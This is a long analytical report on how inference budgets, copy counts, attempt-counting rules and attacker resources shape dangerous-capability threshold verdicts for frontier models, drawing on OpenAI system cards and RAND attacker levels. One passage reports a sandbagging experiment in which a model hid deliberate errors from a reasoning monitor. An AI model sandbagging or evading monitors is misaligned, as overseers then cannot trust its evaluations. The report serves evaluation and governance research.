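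Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, a 750-fold range. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do. OpenAI knows its token output, so it could narrow the range, but it would still have to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind face the same difficulty with thresholds that require enough copies to replace a research staff or a team.

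Worldwide capacity will probably be much larger soon. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running frontier models at once, or billions running efficient open models.

### Ord's argument about the first human-level systems

If the first human-level models are expensive to run, there may be few of them. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this would reduce their early impact.

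Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can then use to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that there could be "millions" of copies. Ord compares training a larger model with reaching the same ability by training a less improved model and using 100 times as much inference compute on each task. With the second approach, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies.

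In the illustrative fleet, this would leave 2,000 copies instead of 200,000. Ord notes that it could also be described as the same number of copies working at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, the chips do a hundredth of the work per day.

The cost of each task would rise as well, possibly above what a person would be paid to do it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, describes how the developer of a cheap human-level system could earn large profits immediately, rent more chips with the money and run still more copies. A system that cost more than human labour would not start this cycle, so researchers could study it, and governments could see demonstrations, before it transformed the economy.

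The argument is less reassuring about misuse. Someone who wants information for a biological or chemical weapon may need a model to perform well on only a few tasks, and Ord points out that inference scaling makes more models good enough for this. The attacker does not need a million copies, so a shortage of chips would not stop her.

### How long would a shortage of copies last?

Falling costs limit how long the argument holds. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI puts the fall at 13-fold. At these rates, a system that is 100 times too expensive would become affordable in 1.8 to 2.9 years.

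Developers also keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Better chips contribute to both this growth and the fall in price, so multiplying the two rates would underestimate how long the shortage will last.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to another of Ord's arguments about inference costs. It agrees that developers pay these costs on every use but predicts that the burden will shrink as the price of a given capability falls. This is compatible with Ord's claim about copies, which concerns the period just after a system first reaches human level. A two-year delay could matter a great deal to a government preparing for such systems, though it would matter less to a developer writing a threshold that has to last for several years.

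Researchers also disagree about whether new abilities are getting more expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined the cost of having agents complete the longer tasks they can now do, and found moderate evidence that their hourly cost is rising. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared each model's cost with that of paying a person for the same task and reached the opposite conclusion. The ratio of model cost to human cost had not increased across successive frontier models, measured at the task length that each model completes half the time. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, that length doubled about every three months.

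Part of the disagreement is over what counts as inference scaling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task uses more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. Ord's shortage arises only if the model's cost grows faster than a person's as tasks get longer. If a model costs 3% as much as a person on both a one-hour task and a forty-hour task, a fleet of fixed size does the same number of human hours of work on either.

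Redwood Research's results weaken the case for expecting the first model that can do a software task to need far more computation than later ones. But they are based on METR's data, which covers mostly software tasks, and the first model that can do a harder kind of work may still need far more.

### Concentrating the fleet

A developer can also make up for a shortage by using a large share of its chips for one purpose. Epoch AI notes that 7 million digital workers would be few compared with the world's workforce, but frontier AI companies have only around 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers.

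These numbers allow a rough test of Ord's argument. If each digital worker took 100 times as much computation, OpenAI's 7 million would fall to 70,000, still seven times the number of people at all the frontier companies. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 400,000 would fall to 4,000, fewer than those companies employ, even if a developer used its whole fleet for research. On the median estimate, then, a hundredfold increase in computation per worker would greatly reduce the effect on the economy but still allow a large effect on AI research.

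A company might need only a small share of its computing resources to run many copies at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid progress in AI, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing resources to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast assumed large improvements in efficiency, so it illustrates how a company could concentrate its computing resources but isn't evidence of what companies can do now.

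Concentrating chips on research agents is costly because those chips can't also serve customers. In Epoch AI's estimates, proxies for demand grow about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. A company that moved half its chips to research would have to turn away business or raise its prices.

If f is the share of the fleet that a developer assigns to a task, the number of copies working on it is

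N = fT / r

Using 5% of the illustrative fleet gives 10,000 copies, and using 50% gives 100,000. A threshold for AI research that assumed the developer's own resources would have to choose f, and today's share may be a poor guide because a developer has more reason to reassign its chips once its model can do useful research. For misuse, the relevant number is how many copies an attacker could run, or how many a model could run with resources it obtained for itself.

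### Can the copies work together?

Running 10,000 copies of a model does not guarantee progress on a single problem. Multi-agent systems, in which model instances divide a task and pass information to each other, often do better than a single agent. But they also tend to use more computation, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of tokens constant.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with groups of agents on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. When both used the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents consistently matched or beat the groups. The paper concludes that much of the reported advantage of multi-agent systems on such questions comes from computation that earlier comparisons did not account for, and from differences in how much earlier text the agents could use.

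Its theoretical explanation uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let X be the original material, Y a message that one agent writes about it, and Z an answer that a second agent produces from that message alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(A; B) is the amount of information that A and B share. The second agent can't recover anything that the first left out of its message. A single agent that still has the original material loses nothing in this way.

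This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. Agents often don't, especially when the text is very long. The paper predicts that groups become competitive when a single agent uses its text imperfectly, or when the group can use more computation in total. Both conditions are likely in the situations that thresholds cover. A search through a large body of software involves far more text than one copy can handle well, and a developer with spare chips has no reason to hold total computation constant.

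Coordination can hurt performance even on easy tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) paired models on problems that each could solve alone, so any loss had to come from working together. It finds that no single number describes this loss. By design, its tasks could not show the main benefit of a group, which is solving problems too large for one model.

Some of the overhead of running many copies comes from agents reading text they don't need. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) cites measurements of systems in which five agents review code. Each review used between 42,000 and 71,000 tokens, and 29–38% of these were redundant text that the agents read but did not act on. If a third of all tokens were redundant, 200,000 copies would do about as much useful work as 133,000 copies with no redundancy.

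The waste can grow quickly in larger groups. Suppose every agent writes 5,000 tokens and reads everything the group has written. Ten agents write 50,000 tokens and read 500,000 between them. A hundred agents write 500,000 and read 50 million, so ten times as many agents do a hundred times as much reading. Large groups therefore need some way to decide which agent receives which information.

### Research with a million copies

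Limits on coordination matter most for thresholds about automated AI research, where a developer might run more copies than the number of people it could hire. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that economic models of this situation leave out an important variable and assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, even if each adds less than the last.

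Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. He proposes that effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for dividing and combining their work. If current tools can make good use of at most 5,000 copies, the other 195,000 in the illustrative fleet add nothing to that project until the tools improve.

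In AI research, some experiments can't begin until others have finished, and some computations inside a training run have to happen in order. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a sequence in which each step depends on the one before. Researchers working in parallel also need to avoid repeating each other's ideas and to learn from each other's results.

Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other's ideas because they have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This repetition also affects the estimate that 200,000 copies with a 1% success rate are worth 2,000 perfect ones, because running more copies on a problem won't help if they all overlook the same solution.

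Copies also have advantages over people. New copies can start with everything the group already knows, and they can share code and experimental records without months of training. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in how well research can be divided among workers when automated researchers replace human ones. He still expects a technological explosion, but argues that its timing depends partly on how quickly coordination tools improve, a question few people have studied.

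### Large groups in practice

Software projects are among the best opportunities for many agents to work together. One example is the 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Porting means rewriting existing software for a different language or system. It suits a large group unusually well because the original program specifies what each part should do and automated tests can check the new version. Researchers developing a new idea seldom have either of these aids, so success at porting is only weak evidence that the same number of agents could automate research.

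Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents on one of its internal platforms. If all of them ran at the same time and wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 1.5 million tokens a second. A platform of this size makes it harder to argue that nobody runs large groups of agents and that thresholds can therefore ignore them. Converting that rate into an equivalent number of researchers would require data on how often the agents succeed and how much of their work overlaps.

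Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead. Repeating the experiment with better tools would show how much that size changes.

A developer could make a similar comparison when it tests a model against a threshold. The table gives one possible design.

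| Run | Copies | Tokens per copy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Divided budget | 100 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Large budget | 100 | 100 million | 10 billion |

Comparing the single copy with the divided budget would show whether splitting the work helps when total computation stays the same. Comparing the divided budget with the large one would show how much the group gains from more tokens. AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average, for up to 50 million tokens. At that rate, the large-budget run would cost roughly $2,000 per task, which a frontier developer could afford for a set of important tasks. These comparisons would not measure how well real defenders would cope with a hundred attacks at once.

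## How can the same model be judged both above and below a threshold?

Two testers can follow the same threshold definition, make no mistakes and still reach opposite verdicts. In a hypothetical example, a model tries to break into a company's server. Each attempt costs $50 and has an independent 3% chance of success. The threshold covers any model that "can break into the server".

A tester who makes five attempts for $250 has a 14% chance of seeing at least one success, so she will probably report that the model is below the threshold. A colleague who makes 100 attempts for $5,000 has a 95% chance, so he will probably report that the same model is above it. The word "can" in the definition doesn't specify a number of attempts, so the definition doesn't determine which report is correct.

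Five failures are weak evidence. A model with a 45% success rate would still fail five attempts in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a 3% success rate with the same confidence, the tester would need 99 failures in a row, which would cost $4,950.

Now suppose the 3% is an average across 100 servers. Three of them have a weakness that the model exploits every time, and the model never gets into the other 97. More attempts at the same servers would then change nothing.

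A model that succeeds in 3% of its attempts on 100 servers might have a 3% chance of breaking into any of them on each attempt, or it might always break into the same three and never into the others. If a tester makes five attempts on each server, she can expect 15 successes in 500 attempts in either case. Those successes will involve about 14 different servers in the first case and only three in the second. She therefore needs the results for each server to work out what a larger budget would add.

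An attacker who will accept any victim can try each server once, and a break-in will cost her about $1,667 on average in both situations. An attacker who wants one particular hospital's server would also pay about $1,667 on average if each attempt on any server had a 3% chance of success. But if only three servers are weak, there is a 97% chance that no amount of money would be enough.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, had an average success rate of at most 5.5% on a set of recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The set contains 20 flaws, according to OpenAI's announcement about Astra. A model that always exploited one flaw and never the others would score 5%. A model with a 5.5% chance on every flaw would score about the same, but with 20 attempts at each, it would exploit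 about two-thirds of them instead of one.

### How OpenAI counts attempts

OpenAI's own cyber tests use several rules for counting attempts. The table takes examples from the Astra card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The last column gives the share of targets a model would solve if it had a 3% chance of success per attempt on every target.

| Test | What counts as success | Share solved by the 3% model |
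|---|---|---|
| Attacking web applications (CVE-Bench) | a single attempt, averaged over three runs | 3% |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code (SRE-Bench) | at least one of 4 attempts | 11% |
| Exploiting known V8 flaws (ExploitBench) | at least one of 5 attempts for full marks | 14% |
| Professional hacking challenges | at least one of 12 attempts | 31% |
| Attacks on simulated networks | at least one of 16 attempts | 39% |

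If a threshold required success on a quarter of targets, this model would pass under the last two rules and fail under the others.

There can be good reasons for a strict rule. OpenAI uses single attempts on CVE-Bench to measure consistency, which matters partly because defenders may notice an attacker who tries many times. A rule that allows many attempts suits an attacker who can rehearse on her own copy of the software. Which rule to use therefore depends on the kind of attack, and a general phrase such as "can exploit" doesn't specify that.

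### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The Critical definition covers attacks on hardened systems without human help and does not specify a budget, so the reasons for the different ratings must come from the tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) relies largely on VulnLMP, an internal test in which a model searches widely used software for unknown flaws and tries to exploit them. For Astra, OpenAI's security experts supervised attacks on a browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer.

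| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | a research scaffold that runs many lines of investigation in parallel | OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold, with up to 64 subagents |
| Elapsed time | several days | 41 hours for the browser, under 12 for the kernel |
| Token budget | not stated | not stated |
| Number of attempts | not stated | not stated |
| Result | parts of exploits, but no complete one | working exploits for both targets |

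Subagents are copies that the main agent assigns part of the work. Their number and the elapsed time give only a rough estimate of Astra's inference compute. Assuming each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, the browser attack would have taken about 7 million output tokens if one copy worked throughout, and about 480 million if the main agent and all 64 subagents did.

Sol had days to work, so it probably didn't fail for lack of time. OpenAI blames poor judgement about which leads to pursue further and how to turn a crash into an exploit, and reports that the breadth of the search was not the main problem. If so, running more copies of Sol in the same way would have added little.

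OpenAI limited its conclusion to "standard configurations", which the card doesn't define. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* similarly reports that the model produced no complete exploit for Chromium or Firefox "under the conditions tested". With these phrases, OpenAI acknowledges that the result depends on resources, but the phrases don't specify how much Sol had.

OpenAI also changed the scaffold and the model at the same time. It no longer uses VulnLMP, and it doesn't report testing Sol on the same browser and kernel with Astra's setup. The two expert assessments alone therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the model.

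Other tests suggest that much of it did. On a set of 22 targets similar to software in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra succeeded at ten and Sol at one. The security company Irregular tested both models on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol 34.

A time limit could also have changed the evidence from the browser attack. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. With a 24-hour limit, OpenAI would have recorded the kernel exploit and nothing for the browser, while a 36-hour limit would have added only the exploit for the less protected version.

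The definition requires success "without human intervention", and the experts could not give Astra ideas or direct its research. But they noticed the missing protections and asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which a strict reader could count as an intervention. A lenient reader could answer that any attacker would test an exploit on the public release and make the same request.

Irregular's testers saw Astra exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the definition of Critical requires hardened targets, someone who had only those results might have concluded that Astra was below Critical. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw Astra succeed against two such targets. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI's setup gave Astra access to the web. The two groups may also have used different budgets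 or different standards for "fully hardened".

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found and exploited serious unknown flaws in several real systems. A reader who ignored the words "hardened" and "many" in the definition of Critical could conclude that Sol had reached that threshold. Stating a budget wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the disagreement is about which targets count.

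### When does efficiency matter?

When OpenAI announced Astra's rating, it cited the model's greater token efficiency and its greater skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Efficiency seems an odd reason for a Critical rating when the definition sets no budget. If two models can do the same task, the one that needs fewer tokens is just cheaper to run.

Suppose that the only difference between the two models is that Astra needs a quarter as many tokens. Then for any budget B,

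S(Astra, B) = S(Sol, 4B)

Whatever Astra achieves with 25 million tokens, Sol would achieve with 100 million. If the threshold sets no limit, both models must get the same verdict. If it allows 50 million tokens, Astra could be above it and Sol below. Efficiency can therefore change the verdict only if the threshold limits tokens, money or time, or if the person applying it assumes an unstated limit.

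Astra's advantage over Sol on SRE-Bench was larger than this equation would allow at the budgets OpenAI used. With four attempts per program, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and Sol solved 68.7%, although Sol used about four times as many output tokens. If the models differed only by the fourfold gap in efficiency, those extra tokens would have let Sol match Astra. Sol might have solved more with a still larger budget.

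Irregular estimated that a successful solution from Astra cost about a third as much as one from Sol, assuming the same price per token for both. If Astra's tokens cost three times as much, a success would cost about the same with either model. The cost per success matters for OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns bottlenecks to attacks at scale, but it matters less for a single attack on a valuable target, where the attacker may not care whether she pays $500 or $1,500.

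OpenAI doesn't treat better efficiency as enough for a Critical rating. In July it also described Sol as more token-efficient than GPT-5.5 at recognising promising leads and dead ends, but still rated Sol High. More plausibly, efficiency supported a verdict based mainly on the working exploits.

The budget can even change which of two models scores higher. ExploitGym is a benchmark of 869 known software flaws that a model has to turn into working attacks. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used similar numbers of output tokens. But GPT-6 Sol's best score was 22.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3% by using many more tokens.

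If a threshold required a score of 25% and allowed the largest budget, the older model would be above it and the newer one below. With a small token limit, a threshold between their scores would put only the newer model above it. OpenAI rated both models High, so their order did not affect the ratings in this case.

A model's result also depends on whether the test limits time or tokens. OpenAI stopped GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on ExploitGym after two or six hours. In its tests of Astra, it limited tokens but not elapsed time. A time limit favours a model that produces tokens quickly, even if it wastes many of them, while a token limit favours a model that uses few.

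### High-compute versions of one model

Companies also sell versions of a model that use more computation on each request, such as OpenAI's Pro modes and Google's Deep Think. This raises the question of whether developers have to assess these versions separately.

GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses parallel computation. OpenAI generally treats the base model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, but tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, considers this acceptable in most cases but promises to point out where it looks suspicious.

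| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Score that would signal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | below 80% | 81.67% | 80% |
| Biochemistry, gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.35 points | 8.29 points | 30 points |
| Attacking web applications | slightly above earlier models | slightly above earlier models | – |
| Professional hacking challenges | too high for the test to be useful | not tested | – |

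In the first row, the extra computation moved the model above the expert baseline. Pro's score on the 60-question test works out to 49 correct answers, one more than the baseline. That margin is too small to show that Pro is dangerous and the base model isn't, but the results do show that a developer can get scores on both sides of a threshold from one set of weights. The overall rating didn't change, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High for biological and chemical risk.

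OpenAI skipped the hacking challenges for Pro because the base model had already done too well for them to measure an improvement. Skipping them is reasonable for judging whether Pro reaches High, but it provides no evidence about Critical, where the extra computation would be more likely to make a difference.

A developer can infer more about GPT-5.5 Pro from the base model's successes than from its failures. If GPT-5.5 succeeds at a task, Pro almost certainly can too, since it has the same weights and uses more computation. OpenAI therefore had little reason to repeat the tests that put GPT-5.5 above the High threshold. But if GPT-5.5 fails a task, Pro may still succeed.

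OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.5 with tests that used high inference compute. If those tests used at least as much compute as Pro does, and used it at least as well, the model's failures on them are also evidence about Pro. To check this, a reader would need to know how much compute the tests and Pro each used.

The reasoning is safer when a developer infers from a stronger model's failure that weaker models would fail too. OpenAI did this with Terra and Luna, two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family. It ruled out Critical for both because Sol, the stronger model, hadn't reached it and they did worse than Sol on other tests. But a lower price could weaken the argument. If Luna costs a tenth as much per attempt, the same budget buys ten times as many attempts, so Sol's failure is weaker evidence that Luna would fail on that budget.

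OpenAI also sells products that let a model work for longer. In September 2026 it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, often delegate work to subagents and have a time budget. OpenAI retested how well Astra respects restrictions, using simulated time budgets from four minutes to one year, but relied on Astra's existing ratings for dangerous capabilities.

This makes no difference for cybersecurity, because Critical is already the highest level. Biology is less clear, because OpenAI rates Astra High but below Critical. The preparedness section for dots has no separate entry for AI self-improvement, where Astra is below High. An agent that works for weeks might do more research than the same model in a five-hour test, so a persistent version could matter more for the self-improvement threshold than for the cyber one.

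Some products let the customer choose how much effort goes into each response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes a version of Sol with a slider for this. OpenAI again treated the model as High. An assessment of such a model has to cover the highest setting available to someone who would misuse it, even if most customers never choose that setting.

### Disagreement, under-testing and motive

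Testers who reach different verdicts can check whether they still disagree after seeing all of each other's results. In the server example, both testers could accept that the model succeeds 3% of the time and costs $50 per attempt, but they might still disagree about whether a realistic attacker would spend $250 or $5,000. More testing of the model wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about the threat.

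Under-testing leaves a verdict without enough evidence to support it. The tester's five failed attempts, for example, are far too few to show that an attacker with $5,000 would also fail. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 failed all 16 trials of a scenario involving forged security certificates. But if the trials were independent, a model that succeeded 17% of the time would still fail all 16 about 5% of the time.

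OpenAI gave Astra very different resources in different tests. In the cyber assessment, it could use 64 subagents for more than a day. In one test related to AI self-improvement, it had to improve a small language model through further training, with one GPU (a chip for running and training models) and five hours, half the time the standard version of the benchmark allows. Based on this and several other tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra was below High for self-improvement. A short test is useful for comparing models, but a low score on it would be weak evidence about what thousands of copies could contribute to OpenAI's research.

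A model could also score misleadingly low by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. These experiments show that a large token budget wouldn't guarantee an accurate measurement if a model sandbagged, though they don't show that Astra does so without instructions.

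The most serious possibility is that a developer chooses a test protocol because it expects that protocol to produce the result it wants. A release may be worth billions of dollars, so developers have an incentive to do this. But readers usually can't tell from a published protocol why the developer chose it. A company that tests with a small budget might want a low score, have limited time, or believe that attackers have little money.

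If every change in a developer's tests made a lower rating more likely, that would be stronger evidence, because the pattern would be hard to explain as coincidence. OpenAI's recent changes are mixed. Between April and July 2026, it lowered the score that would signal concern on a protein-binding test from 50% to 30%, which made a high rating more likely. It also raised the equivalent score on a DNA-design test from 80% to 90%, which made a high rating less likely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and 13.7% on these tests, respectively, so neither change affected the verdict.

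OpenAI ran the tests that led to Astra's Critical rating, published the rating and delayed parts of the model's development and release. This is also evidence against the claim that OpenAI always chooses tests to avoid its highest rating, but it doesn't show how OpenAI chose the test conditions for Sol or any other model.

Outsiders would learn more if they knew when a developer set its thresholds as well as what protocol it used. In the Astra card, OpenAI introduced three new tests of the ability to help create novel biological threats. It published Astra's results at the same time as the scores that would signal concern, which it based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the threshold on all three tests. Readers can't tell from this whether OpenAI set the thresholds before or after it saw the results. A dated record made before testing would show which came first,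 and internal records of abandoned runs or rejected protocols could show whether the developer had tried alternatives that gave a less convenient answer.

### Do "cannot rule out" decisions solve the problem?

Developers can reply that exact budgets matter little, because experts weigh all the evidence and treat a model as above the threshold whenever they can't rule out that it is.

Astra's cyber rating supports this reply. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitored the model's actions during training and testing. It confirmed the rating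 on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for a definite result, these precautions would have started more than three weeks later.

OpenAI was also cautious about Astra's biological and chemical capabilities. Astra scored above the level that signals concern on three of the four tests for High, although OpenAI thought two of them might no longer be informative. OpenAI treated Astra as High but acknowledged that later laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

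One of those three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra refused many of the questions about practical laboratory knowledge and answered 63.3% correctly, below the 80% expert baseline. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI reported both scores to avoid underestimating what the model can do, and treated the result as above the baseline.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case for the developers' reply. Sol found promising flaws in hardened software and built parts of exploits, and OpenAI had warned in April that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI still ruled out Critical because it believed that the obstacle was judgement and that a wider search would not have removed it. But it didn't publish how Sol's progress changed as the budget grew, so outsiders can't check whether Sol had stopped improving.

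More caution wouldn't necessarily have settled the matter, because a "cannot rule out" rule still needs a budget. In the server example, suppose the threshold now requires at least a 50% chance of breaking in. A tester who sees three successes in 100 attempts can be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is below 7.6%, and also 95% confident that it is above 0.8%.

| Attacker's budget | Attempts | Success rate per attempt needed for a 50% chance | Verdict |
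|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 5 | 12.9% | the tester can rule it out |
| $5,000 | 100 | 0.7% | the model is above the threshold |

Two developers could apply the same cautious rule to these results and confidently reach opposite verdicts. The rule covers what to do when they are unsure about the success rate, but it doesn't specify the attacker's budget.

A developer can reduce the harm a wrong verdict could cause by strengthening safeguards before a model reaches the next threshold. OpenAI added safeguards to Sol and released it in phases because, as the OpenAI preview notes, benchmarks cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. But a Critical rating would also have required safeguards during development, including while OpenAI was testing Sol on hacking tasks, and stronger safeguards at release apply only from then on.

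## Whose resources should a threshold assume?

A capability threshold should assume the resources of whoever could cause the harm it describes, so no single budget suits every threshold. For a novice trying to make a known biological weapon, those resources may be a $20 subscription and a few months of spare time. For automated AI research, they are a large share of the developer's chips.

Developers have mostly described attackers loosely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety frameworks as of April 2026. Four frameworks describe no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks, and others use labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. Microsoft asks its testers to extrapolate from the resources they use to those available to attackers. *Evaluating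 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks what resources Microsoft assumes attackers have.

The AI company Magic gives the most specific description. Its 2024 policy refers to a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million in compute and has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could work from that but would still have to decide what counts as substantial.

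### Attackers described by money, people and time

A developer that wants to be this specific can borrow from computer security. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of "operational capacity" for a 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. Each level is described by the largest operation it covers. The first four columns below summarise the definitions, and the last two convert them into attempts and copies.

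| Operation | People | Time | Budget | Most attempts at $168 each | Copies needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Professional, opportunistic | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 | 59 | 2 |
| Crime syndicate | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | 6,000 | 42 |
| Leading state, standard | 100 | a year | $10 million | 60,000 | 105 |
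| Top state, highest priority | 1,000 | years | $1 billion | 6 million | 3,500 |

The conversion uses GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's Zero Energy range, which cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. If an attacker has a budget M and H hours, and each attempt costs c and lasts h hours, then the number of attempts k and the number of copies N are

k = M / c

N = k × h / H

For the crime syndicate, $1 million pays for about 6,000 attempts. If "several months" means three, or about 2,190 hours, the group needs 42 copies running continuously to finish all the attempts in that time. The other rows use periods of three days, three weeks, one year and three years.

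A level defined by money and time can therefore supply two of the values missing from a capability threshold. The number of attempts is an upper limit, because RAND's budgets cover the whole operation. A syndicate that spent a tenth of its budget on running the model could afford about 600 attempts, while an amateur who did the same would have $100, which is not enough for a single attempt.

Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects what an attacker can sustain. At $168 per attempt, five attempts would use up the amateur's budget. A hundred attempts would cost $16,800, more than the opportunistic professional has.

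Elicitation effort is harder to infer from RAND's definitions. Ten people working for three months provide about 130 person-weeks, but they spend some of that time choosing targets, avoiding detection and collecting the money. RAND describes their experience in information security, which doesn't indicate how well they can build a scaffold or retrain a model.

Zhang's own scheme has a separate scale for this. People at the lowest level write prompts in an existing product. At the second level they run a model on infrastructure they control, at the third they build tools and workflows around it, and at the fourth they change its weights, for example by fine-tuning. Zhang suggests matching the test to the level. A test for the lowest level might only try prompts that get around refusals, while a test for the fourth could add fine-tuning and scaffolds. This gives testers a list of methods to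 use, which may be as close as a threshold can get to stating effort.

The other five scales cover knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Separate scales are useful because an attacker can be strong on one and weak on another. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiologist who works alone for several months in a university laboratory with less than $1,000. By money alone, he would rank with the amateur hacker in RAND's scheme. But he needs far less teaching than a novice would, so a test for him should examine whether the model helps with planning and logistics.

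Because of its purpose, RAND's scheme also groups attackers with very different resources. The third level includes both crime syndicates and insiders, such as a senior researcher at the AI company, because defending against either requires a similar investment. The insider has much less money but much more access. For a capability threshold, $1 million would be a poor estimate of the insider's resources, because an employee with access to the company's chips might be able to run more copies than a syndicate could pay for.

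### Novices, criminals and states

A novice needs only one copy and few tokens, so a subscription is enough. Zhang gives prices of $20 and $100 a month for two Claude subscriptions in April 2026. The novice is limited by elicitation, because she uses the product as she finds it, and by the physical work. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, notes that harm to public safety often requires physical infrastructure, a way to distribute a weapon, or other complex steps in the physical world.

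People with few resources can still get substantial help from models. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. The trial tested knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about whether the same people could have succeeded in a laboratory.

The number of novices can matter more than the number of copies each one runs. RAND (2024) points out that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that at least one success is more likely when many people try. If 10,000 novices each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of making a weapon, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%, but a test of one novice would almost certainly record a failure. Whoever sets the threshold's success rate should therefore consider how many people might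 try.

Staff has often been the scarce resource for criminal groups. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the effort per victim by dividing an attacker's staff by the number of targets. Ten people who target 1,000 organisations a month can give each one a hundredth of one person's working month, or about an hour and a half.

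A model could change that. At $168 per 15-hour run, the group could run the model against every target for $168,000, and about 21 copies could finish the list in a month. The limit would then be money per target. If one run in fifty led to a payment, payments would have to average more than $8,400 to cover the cost of the model. A threshold for this kind of crime should therefore assume a cost per success that leaves the group a profit.

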